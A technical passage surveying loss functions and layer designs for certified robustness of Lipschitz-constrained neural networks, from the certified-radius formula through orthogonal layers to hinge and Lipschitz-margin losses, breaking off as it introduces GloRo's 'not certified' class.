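# Loss functions for certified training of Lipschitz-constrained neural networks

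## What a Lipschitz certificate is and what the loss must achieve

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is a classifier whose output cannot change faster than a known rate as its input changes. Anyone who runs the network can use this rate to compute, for each prediction, a distance within which no change to the input will alter that prediction. Certified training tries to make those distances large while keeping the predictions accurate. How well it does this depends largely on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

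Such guarantees are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ from ordinary ones by too little for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, traces them to two independent discoveries in 2013 and 2014. The work behind one of these already attributed adversarial examples to the large factor by which deep networks can amplify a small disturbance. Many defences followed, but they commonly held against the attacks of their day and then weakened under better ones. The best known defence, adversarial training, trains on the worst disturbances an attack can find. It offers no guarantee, because the search for the worst disturbance is only approximate.

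A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative for large networks, takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, so its guarantee holds only with high probability and can require 100,000 evaluations per input. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one forward pass. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports certifying the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in under half a second.

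### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

A network f turns an input x into a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z. The double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length, also called the l2 norm. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.3. By convention here, L is a constant that stays fixed and K is one that training may change.

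The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias, is the spectral norm of W. This norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W. The bias does not affect the constant because it shifts every output by the same amount. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Nearly every standard layer has a finite constant, but the dot-product attention used in transformers does not.

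Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is infeasible in practice because the problem is NP-hard, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*. The product bound, which multiplies together the bounds for each layer, takes little computation. If the first layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the second by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6, and so on through the network.

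This bound is safe but can be far too high, because successive layers may stretch different directions the most. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. Overestimating the constant of a single layer loosens the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the sigmoid activation has constant 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. Using 1 makes the product four times larger for each sigmoid layer.

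### From the margin to a certified radius

The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct when M is positive, and a certificate gives a lower bound on how far the input must move before M can reach zero.

Suppose the input moves by a distance d. The list of scores then moves by at most L·d. Let the correct class's score fall by a and some rival's score rise by b. These are two entries in the list of changes, so a² + b² ≤ (L·d)². The gap between the two classes shrinks by a + b, and under that constraint a + b is largest when a and b are equal, each being L·d/√2. Their sum is then √2·L·d. So the √2 comes from the worst case, in which the whole permitted movement goes into two scores, half of its square into each. The same argument covers every rival, and the prediction therefore cannot change while √2·L·d is smaller than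 M. The certified radius is

r = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a loss on it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) proved the version for a general l_p norm in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. The factor in their version is 2^((p − 1)/p), which equals √2 for p = 2 and approaches 2 as p goes to infinity, because in the l_∞ norm both scores can change by the full amount at once.

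Suppose a network with L = 1 gives the correct class a score of 2.1 and its closest rival 1.4. The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The usual test radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, about 0.141, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, so this prediction passes easily. That test radius is small, since a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image shifts each one by less than one brightness level out of 255.

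A large margin is little evidence of robustness without a known L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used 56-layer design, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only about 0.34. The ResNet's margin is thirty times larger, yet its prediction fails at less than a third of that radius. These figures also give a lower bound on the ResNet's Lipschitz constant. A drop of 10.2 over 0.07 is a slope of about 146, and dividing by √2 gives an L of at least roughly 100.

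### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The derivation assumed that the correct score could fall and the rival's rise, each at the worst rate the overall constant allows. Often they cannot. Two classes that rely on similar features have scores that tend to rise and fall together, and then the difference between them changes slowly. Leino and colleagues therefore bound the difference directly. For classes i and j, let K_ij be a Lipschitz constant for the single number f_i(x) − f_j(x). A prediction of class i is safe within the smallest of the ratios

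(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / K_ij

taken over all rivals j.

K_ij is easy to compute when the last layer is linear. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the bound for everything before the last layer by ‖w_i − w_j‖, where w_i and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores. The result is at most √2 times the product bound for the whole network. The refinement gains nothing if the rows are orthogonal and have length 1, because they are then √2 apart, but it gains more as the rows get closer together.

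A class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. Suppose the example has a third class with score 1.2, and the pairwise constants are 0.7 for the runner-up and 1.4 for the third class. Dividing each score gap by its constant gives 0.7/0.7 = 1.0 for the runner-up and 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 for the third class. The radius is the smaller value, 0.64, which is still larger than the 0.495 that the general formula gave.

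### Certified robust accuracy and tightness

A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction is certified too. The standard measure, certified robust accuracy (CRA), therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated ε.

CRA is a lower bound on a network's accuracy under the worst possible disturbance of size ε. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might do more damage. At ε = 36/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues has a CRA of 58.4% and an accuracy under attack of 69.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 77.0%. Their conventionally trained network has a CRA of 0.0%, an accuracy under attack of 31.9%, and an accuracy on unaltered images of 85.7%.

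Part of the gap comes from the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. Tightness measures that part as an empirical lower bound on the Lipschitz constant divided by the upper bound used for certification. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) obtains the lower bound by taking 4,000 pairs of training images and adjusting each pair over 1,000 optimisation steps to maximise the change in the score difference relative to the distance between the images. A better search could only raise this lower bound, so the true tightness is at least the reported figure.

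Leino and colleagues report a tightness of 83% on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on the harder, 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. At 47%, using the exact Lipschitz constant could at most roughly double each certified radius. They estimate that using the lower bound on CIFAR-10 would raise CRA from 58% to 64%, but robustness would no longer be proven.

Training strongly affects how tight the bound is. In an experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the upper bound for an ordinary network was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Training the same architecture with their margin loss reduced this ratio to 1.42 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

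A global Lipschitz constant must account for steep regions of the network even where no data lie, but this need not limit which points can be certified. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's local constants suffice to certify a finite set of points, then another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with one global constant. Training may not find that classifier.

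### Softmax cross-entropy and the mismatch of scale

Most classifiers learn by minimising softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, so the loss depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, it is ln(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin.

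In the two-class example, scores of 2.1 and 1.4 give the correct class a probability of 0.67, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.40. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 7 and the Lipschitz constant to 10, so the radius is 7/(10·√2), which is 0.495 as before. Every prediction and certificate stays the same, but the probability rises to 0.999 and the loss falls to 0.0009. The loss changes because cross-entropy depends on the margin alone, not on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant that determines the certificate.

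The effect on training is clearest at the test radius. The table gives the two-class loss for inputs at three certified radii, in networks that differ only in the scale of their scores.

| Lipschitz constant | Margin needed to certify 36/255 | Loss at radius 0 | Loss at half the test radius | Loss at the test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
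| 100 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The loss is a poor guide to CRA with a constant of either 1 or 100. With a constant of 1, an input on the decision boundary and an input that just passes the test have almost the same loss, so training only weakly favors the second. It also keeps adjusting the network for inputs that passed much earlier in training. With a constant of 100, the loss and its gradient are almost zero by half the required radius, so training barely pushes the input further from the boundary.

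Béthune and colleagues argue that the loss, rather than a weakness of the networks, explains part of the poor accuracy reported in earlier work on 1-Lipschitz networks. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant yields a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions and the same robustness, so the constraint alone does not rule out any decision boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which is pure memorisation. The constraint does change the loss, however, and most software leaves the temperature, which sets the scale of scores inside the softmax, at 1.

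The mismatch differs between the two kinds of network. In a hard-constrained network, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, so L = 1 throughout training and the first row of the table applies. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their margins can add up to at most √2·d, however long training runs, so cross-entropy can never reach zero.

In a soft-constrained network the weights are free, and only the loss limits the bound K, which is computed during training. Under plain cross-entropy, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten lowers the loss on every correctly classified input without enlarging any certified radius. Penalising K prevents this but creates the opposite problem. Losch and colleagues observe that as K shrinks, the scores shrink with it while the softmax keeps its fixed width, so training points remain inside the margin that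 the loss was meant to push them out of. Their clearest evidence is a toy problem of two interlocking crescents. K does not have to be small, however. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has a K of about 709 and a CRA of 61.3% at 36/255, because its margins are proportionally large.

A useful loss therefore has to tie the margin it rewards to the network's Lipschitz constant K. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an amount proportional to K to the score of every incorrect class during training. The loss published with almost-orthogonal layers, a hard-constrained design, uses a fixed offset and temperature, which is enough when K does not change. The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss of Losch and colleagues divides the scores by the current K at every step.

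## Keeping the norm of each layer bounded

In the product bound, small deviations from 1 compound with depth. Twenty layers of norm 1.05 multiply to 2.65, and twenty of norm 0.95 multiply to 0.36. A certifiable network therefore needs every layer's norm to be 1 or very close to it. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they act. A penalty in the loss can pull the weights toward matrices of norm 1, the layer can convert its weights into a matrix of norm at most 1, or the optimizer can keep the weights within the set of such matrices. The choice also affects the margin loss, because a penalty leaves a soft-constrained network whose bound K still has to be computed, while the other two methods give a hard-constrained network with L = 1.

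Most of these methods aim for orthogonal matrices. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. (A matrix with fewer rows than columns can only satisfy WWᵀ = I.) A norm of 1 requires only the largest singular value to be 1, but if the others are small, the layer shrinks most differences between inputs, which also shrinks the margins.

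### Penalties in the loss

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalised each weight matrix by

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The gradient of this term is 2β·W(WᵀW − I). One step of gradient descent with step size α subtracts α times the gradient from W. If α and β are both 1/2, the factor 2αβ is also 1/2, and the step is

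W ← W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is one step of Björck orthogonalization, a classical algorithm that turns a matrix into a nearby orthogonal one. Each step replaces every singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, while a singular value of exactly 0 stays at 0. Brau and colleagues note that convergence is certain for values between 0 and 1, so it is safest to scale W down to a norm of at most 1 before starting.

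In actual training the pull toward 1 is far weaker. After each ordinary weight update, Cisse and colleagues took one step, replacing W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, and chose β = 0.0003 for CIFAR-10. (The Björck step corresponds to β = 1/2 in this form, because the gradient printed in their paper omits the factor of 2.) At 0.0003, a singular value of 0.5 moves only to 0.5001. Near 1, each step removes about 0.06% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through the training images at their batch size. Meanwhile, updates from the classification loss can move the singular values away from 1. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1, which is about as much as one could expect from such small steps.

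A penalty on the layer norms helps keep the network's Lipschitz constant small, but a certificate still requires a valid bound on that constant. If twenty layers each have a norm of 1.05, certifying the network as though its Lipschitz constant were 1 can make the stated radii 2.65 times too large. Computing the norms after training and dividing the margin by their product gives valid but smaller radii. Cisse and colleagues measured accuracy under a one-step attack and did not certify any radii.

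*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) describes a penalty on only the largest singular value, whereas the Parseval term acts on all of them. At each step, the penalty adds λσuvᵀ to the gradient of W, where σ is the spectral norm of W, v is the direction that W stretches most, u is the direction of the stretched vector, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

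Finding σ exactly at every step would take too long, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and scales the result to length 1 to get u, then multiplies u by Wᵀ and scales again to get a new v. Each round stretches the part of v along the top singular direction more than the rest, so v turns toward that direction and the length of Wv approaches σ. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, and a v that starts halfway between the two singular directions, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Underestimating σ in this way does little harm in a penalty but matters in a certificate. One training step barely changes W, so one round per step is usually enough if the method reuses v from the previous step.

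The same estimate can serve as a constraint. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) divides W by max(1, σ/c), which rescales the matrix only when its norm exceeds a cap c. In the paper's experiments, networks trained faster with this cap than with the norm forced to equal c.

### Why an orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and multiplies it with the patch underneath at each position. The kernel can be written as a matrix with one row per output channel, and the Parseval and spectral-norm penalties both act on this matrix. But patches overlap, so the same pixel enters the calculation several times, and the kernel matrix does not reflect this.

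For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.707, 0.707) has length 1, so its one-row matrix counts as orthogonal. Sliding it along the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 1.414 at every position, while sliding it along 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 0. The layer's singular values therefore range from 0 to 1.414, although the kernel matrix has a single singular value of 1.

Cisse and colleagues corrected for the overlap by dividing the layer's output by the square root of the number of entries in the window. This makes the bound valid but can shrink the output much more than necessary. For a 3×3 kernel, the divisor is 3. A kernel whose only nonzero entry is 1 shifts the image without changing its norm, but the correction would reduce that norm to a third.

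*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that makes the whole layer orthogonal. The layer's full matrix has one row for each output channel at each position, and all these rows must be perpendicular. An orthogonal kernel ensures this only for rows at the same position, so it is necessary but not sufficient. Convolving the kernel with itself checks rows at different positions as well, because it multiplies the kernel with every overlapping shifted copy. The result must be 1 for each channel with its own unshifted copy and 0 everywhere else. The kernel (0.707, 0.707) gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5 instead of 0, 1 and 0. The penalty is the sum of the squared deviations, here 0.5, and the computation it takes does not depend on the size of the image.

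*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) uses this penalty to bound the layer's norm. With circular padding, where the image wraps around at its edges, the largest singular value of 𝒦𝒦ᵀ − I is at most √(a · penalty). Here 𝒦 is the layer's full matrix, and a depends on the kernel size, stride and number of channels but not on the image size. For layers with more outputs than inputs, the bound applies to 𝒦ᵀ𝒦 − I instead. For a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and 128 channels in and out, √a is about 34, so a penalty of 10⁻⁶ limits the deviation to 0.034 and the norm to √1.034, or about 1.017. Across twenty such layers, the product of the norms could still reach 1.40.

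Achour and colleagues also found that exact orthogonality is sometimes impossible. With circular padding, orthogonal convolutions exist for nearly every layer shape in use, except the 1×1, stride-2 shortcuts in standard residual networks. Zero padding, the more common choice, surrounds the image with zeros and is much more restrictive. At stride 1, an orthogonal convolution must then have all its nonzero weights at the centre of the kernel, so it can mix channels but cannot combine neighbouring pixels. Nearly orthogonal layers remain possible. Even with circular padding, optimisation does not always bring the penalty to its minimum. When Achour and colleagues minimised the penalty alone for 44,924 layer shapes, the layers that stayed far from orthogonal all had inputs and outputs of equal size, which is a very common case.

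### The AOL rescaling theorem

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, built the bound into the layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix P, and the layer uses a rescaled version W. Column i of W is column i of P divided by √s_i, where s_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. Columns of zeros stay unchanged. They proved that W has a spectral norm of at most 1 for any P.

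The proof is short. Let v be any vector of length 1 and set w_i = v_i/√s_i, so that Wv = Pw. Then

‖Wv‖² = Σ_ij (PᵀP)_ij · w_i · w_j
≤ Σ_ij |(PᵀP)_ij| · (w_i² + w_j²)/2
= Σ_i s_i · w_i²
= Σ_i v_i² = 1.

The inequality holds because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The next line follows because PᵀP is symmetric, so the w_i² terms and the w_j² terms contribute equally.

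The matrix P = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The row sums of PᵀP = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of P by √2 and √3 gives W = [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]], whose singular values are 1 and √(1/6), or about 0.41. The table compares this rescaling with other treatments of P.

| Treatment of P | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 0.62 |
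| Divide by the spectral norm | 1 | 0.38 |
| AOL rescaling | 1 | 0.41 |
| Divide by the norm, then one Björck step | 1 | 0.55 |
| Replace by the nearest orthogonal matrix | 1 | 1 |

AOL does slightly better here than dividing by the norm, and it needs no iteration. It still shrinks vectors in one direction to 41% of their length, because the columns of P are not perpendicular. If they were, PᵀP would have zeros off the diagonal, the rescaling would only set each column's length to 1, and W would be orthogonal.

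This explains why training favours orthogonal matrices even though the loss has no orthogonality term. Overlapping columns make some outputs smaller, which reduces the margins and raises the loss, so gradient descent can lower the loss by reducing the overlap. The argument assumes a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins. The AOL loss does this for longer than plain cross-entropy because of its offset.

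Prach and Lampert found that in a trained convolutional layer, the convolutional equivalent of WᵀW had diagonal entries close to 1 and most other entries close to 0, though in a second architecture a few off-diagonal entries were clearly not close to 0. They had initialised every layer so that the bound was tight, so this is stronger evidence that training keeps layers nearly orthogonal than that it makes them so. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that AOL layers that do not start out orthogonal also end up nearly orthogonal.

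For convolutions, AOL computes the row sums by adding up the absolute values of the self-convolution that Wang and colleagues use, over all shifts and channels. The kernel (0.707, 0.707) has a sum of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so AOL divides it by √2 and gets (0.5, 0.5), and convolution with this kernel has a norm of exactly 1. The method works with zero padding and adds no computation at prediction time, because the rescaled weights can be stored.

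### Gradient attenuation and the MaxMin activation

Small singular values also slow down training. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, and a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can shorten the gradient but not lengthen it. If each of twenty layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, the first layer receives only 12% of it, an effect called gradient attenuation. Ordinary networks can compensate with larger weights, but the Lipschitz constraint rules that out. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, conclude that every layer should preserve the gradient's length, which requires orthogonal weights and a suitable activation function.

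ReLU is unsuitable in a plain stack of layers because no gradient passes through the entries it sets to zero. If half the entries are negative and the gradient is spread evenly across all entries, each ReLU multiplies the gradient's norm by 1/√2, so twenty ReLUs reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value.

MaxMin avoids this loss of norm by sorting the entries in pairs, outputting the larger of each pair followed by the smaller. It maps (−3, 2) to (2, −3), whereas ReLU would give (0, 2). Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the norm of both the output and the gradient. The function is still nonlinear because whether it swaps the entries of a pair depends on the input.

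Singla and colleagues showed that MaxMin is one of the Householder activations, which leave vectors on one side of a plane unchanged and reflect those on the other side across it. They proved that a continuous, length-preserving function that switches between two linear pieces across a plane must involve such a reflection. Hu and colleagues describe MaxMin as rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate, and rotating back. LipNeXt drops the rotations and takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels.

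### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Several designs compute an exactly orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. Two of them start by subtracting the transpose of a parameter matrix from the matrix itself, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The table's last column gives a two-dimensional example, with A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] for the first two maps and a V with the single column (1, 1) for the third.

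| Map | Orthogonal matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Rotation by 90° |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Rotation by 57° |
| Block reflector | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Reflection of (x, y) to (−y, −x) |

The Cayley map gives an orthogonal W because transposing A swaps I − A with I + A, so the factors in WᵀW cancel to leave the identity. The exponential exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. The block reflector preserves lengths because it flips every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged.

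Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, chose the reflector because it requires little computation. V can have far fewer columns than rows, which makes the matrix to invert small. However, a single layer can produce only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so it cannot produce a rotation by 57°. Two reflections in a row can produce such a rotation, and Lai and colleagues found deep networks of these layers competitive with those built on other orthogonal maps. They keep V narrow because the formula always gives −I when V is square and invertible, and the layer then cannot learn anything.

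All of this takes more computation for convolutions. A Fourier transform turns a circular convolution into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency. The Cayley and block-reflector layers make each of those matrices orthogonal and then transform back, which requires complex-number arithmetic and two Fourier transforms per layer, even at prediction time. The exponential layer, SOC (skew orthogonal convolution), stays in image space and applies a finite number of terms of the series as repeated convolutions. Lai and colleagues point to earlier findings that the truncation error can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1, so the constant is worth checking when a layer is only approximately orthogonal.

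### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its input to the output of some function g. The design helps very deep networks to train, but if g has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and twenty such layers give a product bound of about a million. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Brau and colleagues include in their tutorial, keeps the input at full strength and subtracts a carefully scaled term:

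x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

where θ is an unrestricted matrix, ‖θ‖ its spectral norm and b a bias.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For two inputs that differ by d, ReLU multiplies each entry of the difference θd by some number between 0 and 1. If E is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the outputs differ by (I − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀEθ)d. The matrix θᵀEθ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖θ‖², so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and cannot lengthen d.

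In one dimension, with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so the gradient never vanishes even though the layer contains a ReLU. A plain stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value. CPL needs ‖θ‖, which is usually estimated by power iteration. A later variant, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), avoids computing this norm by dividing by the AOL row sums instead of ‖θ‖².

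### Updates that stay on the manifold

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line, so it leaves this surface. If each step is meant to rotate the weights by 0.1 radians in some plane, adding the corresponding straight-line update also stretches vectors in that plane by a factor of 1.005 per step, or 1.64 after 100 steps.

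LipNeXt replaces the addition with a multiplication. If X is the current orthogonal matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the optimizer computes XᵀG and keeps only its skew-symmetric part A, which discards the component that would move X off the surface of orthogonal matrices. The new matrix is X·exp(−ηA), where η is the step size. It is orthogonal because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. SOC uses the same exponential, but LipNeXt applies it to the update, which is small enough that a few terms of the series suffice. For the smallest updates, Hu and colleagues stop after the squared term, which can raise the norm by at most about two parts in ten million per step. After each pass through the data, they replace X by the nearest orthogonal matrix so that the errors don't accumulate. Leaving out this reset lowered CRA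 on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

The method applies to square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and then reverses the mixing. Its forward pass consists mostly of ordinary matrix multiplications, which run well in low precision. They trained networks of up to two billion parameters this way.

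### The last layer when there are many classes

The final layer turns the network's internal features into scores, with one row of weights per class. Making it orthogonal forces every row to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to all the others. Singla and colleagues argue that this hampers learning. Raising a class's score on an image means turning that class's row toward the image's features, but the other rows must then turn too to stay perpendicular, which disturbs what the network has learned about their classes. Each row must stay perpendicular to 99 others when there are 100 classes, compared with 9 when there are 10.

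Their alternative, last-layer normalization, keeps each row at length 1 but lets it point in any direction. Without a limit on their length, the rows grew during training and the certificates shrank. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, normalization raised one network's accuracy on unaltered images by 4.80 percentage points and its CRA at 36/255 by 4.71.

With this change, the network as a whole no longer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the formula M/√2 for the certified radius does not apply. The radius has to come from the pairwise constants, which here are the distances ‖w_i − w_j‖ between rows. Rows of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, if they point in opposite directions, and M/√2 would then overstate the radius by 41%.

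Leaving the rows free also changes the radius that a fixed offset in the loss corresponds to. With perpendicular rows, a margin of √2·ε certifies a radius of ε against every other class. With free rows, the same margin certifies 2.8ε against a class whose row is 0.5 away, but only 0.7ε against one whose row points the opposite way. Using the same margin for every pair is therefore too strict for similar classes and too lenient for opposite ones, unless the loss divides each gap by the distance between the rows.

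## Margin losses built on the Lipschitz bound

An input counts toward certified robust accuracy at radius ε only if its margin M exceeds √2·L·ε. Training cannot use this test directly because a yes-or-no outcome has zero gradient almost everywhere. Researchers have proposed smoother substitutes, which differ mainly in which rival classes they include and how strongly they favor a larger margin once an input has passed the test.

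The running example is a network with L = 1 that scores the correct class 3.0 and the two rival classes 2.2 and 0.5. The margin is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The input is certified at ε = 36/255, which requires a margin of 0.20, but not at ε = 1, which requires 1.41. Plain cross-entropy is 0.43 at both radii because it does not depend on ε.

### The hinge loss

Brau and colleagues derive the simplest substitute from the test itself. The hinge loss is the amount by which the margin falls short:

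max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

In the example it is 0 at ε = 36/255 and 1.41 − 0.8, or about 0.61, at ε = 1. Its gradient raises the correct score and lowers the highest rival score at the same constant rate until the margin reaches the target, and then stops. An input that misses the target by 5 therefore gets the same push as one that misses by 0.05. (Push here means the size of the gradient with respect to a score.)

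The hinge loss stops increasing an input's margin once it reaches the target, so training inputs can end up with exactly the required margin, and test inputs usually have slightly smaller margins. Training at a larger ε than the one used for testing leaves room for this drop. If an input fails certification at ε, its hinge loss at 2ε is more than √2·L·ε. The average hinge loss at 2ε, divided by √2·L·ε, is therefore an upper bound on the fraction of inputs that fail certification at ε.

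The hinge works only while L stays fixed. In a soft-constrained network, halving all the scores halves the loss on every failing input without changing any certificate. A network that gives all classes the same score on every input has the minimum loss of zero, since M and K are then both zero.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Cross-entropy does not have that trivial minimum. A network with equal scores for ten classes pays ln 10, or 2.30, on every input. Tsuzuku and colleagues kept cross-entropy and moved the certificate inside it. During training they add √2·c·K to the score of every incorrect class, where c is the radius they want to certify, so the loss for correct class y is

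−ln [ e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(f_i + √2·c·K)) ].

After the shift, the correct class has the highest score only if the input passes the test at radius c, so ordinary classification training on the shifted scores trains the network for certification. In the example, the loss is 0.50 for c = 36/255 and 1.16 for c = 1.

With two classes the formula reduces to ln(1 + e^(−(M − √2·c·K))), which shows how it handles the mismatch of scale. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both M and K by ten, and therefore M − √2·c·K as well. This lowers the loss on inputs that pass the test at radius c and raises it on inputs that fail. At the boundary, where M = √2·c·K, the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) for any K, whereas plain cross-entropy there depends on K.

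Gradient descent lowers each rival logit in proportion to its shifted probability. It also lowers K, for which the gradient is √2·c times the sum of those probabilities. In the example, this gradient is 0.97 for c = 1 but only 0.08 for c = 36/255.

If c is too large, the pressure to reduce K dominates and, as Tsuzuku and colleagues note, constant functions become optimal. A two-class case shows where this starts. Two training images of different classes, a distance d apart, have margins that add up to at most √2·K·d. If c is more than d/2, the two required margins add up to more than that, so M − √2·c·K is negative on average for any K above zero. The loss is a convex function of this quantity, and its average over the pair must then exceed ln 2, the loss of a constant network. For such a pair, the largest useful radius is half the distance between the images.

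In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues tested Lipschitz-margin training with a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Under a strong attack that could change each image by up to 0.5, accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary weight decay and 17.9% for a Parseval network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. They attribute part of the gap in robustness to batch normalization, which rescales each channel and can undo the effect of penalties on the weight matrices. Lipschitz-margin training accounts for this by including the layer's scaling factors in K. The certified radii were small, with a median just above 0.029. Training with c = 0.1, after a small change to the architecture, raised the median above 0.08 but reduced accuracy to 86%.

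The loss still has two weaknesses. It applies the full shift to every rival from the first training step, even for inputs that the network still misclassifies, and this strongly restricts K before the network has learned much. The softmax also has a fixed width, so at ε = 36/255 the example still incurs a loss of 0.50 despite having four times the margin it needs. The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss later addressed this second problem.

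### GloRo's "not certified" class

Leino and colleagues put the shift into an extra class instead. Their GloRo networks (short for globally robust) append one more score, written f_⊥, which stands for "not certified". If j is the predicted class, then

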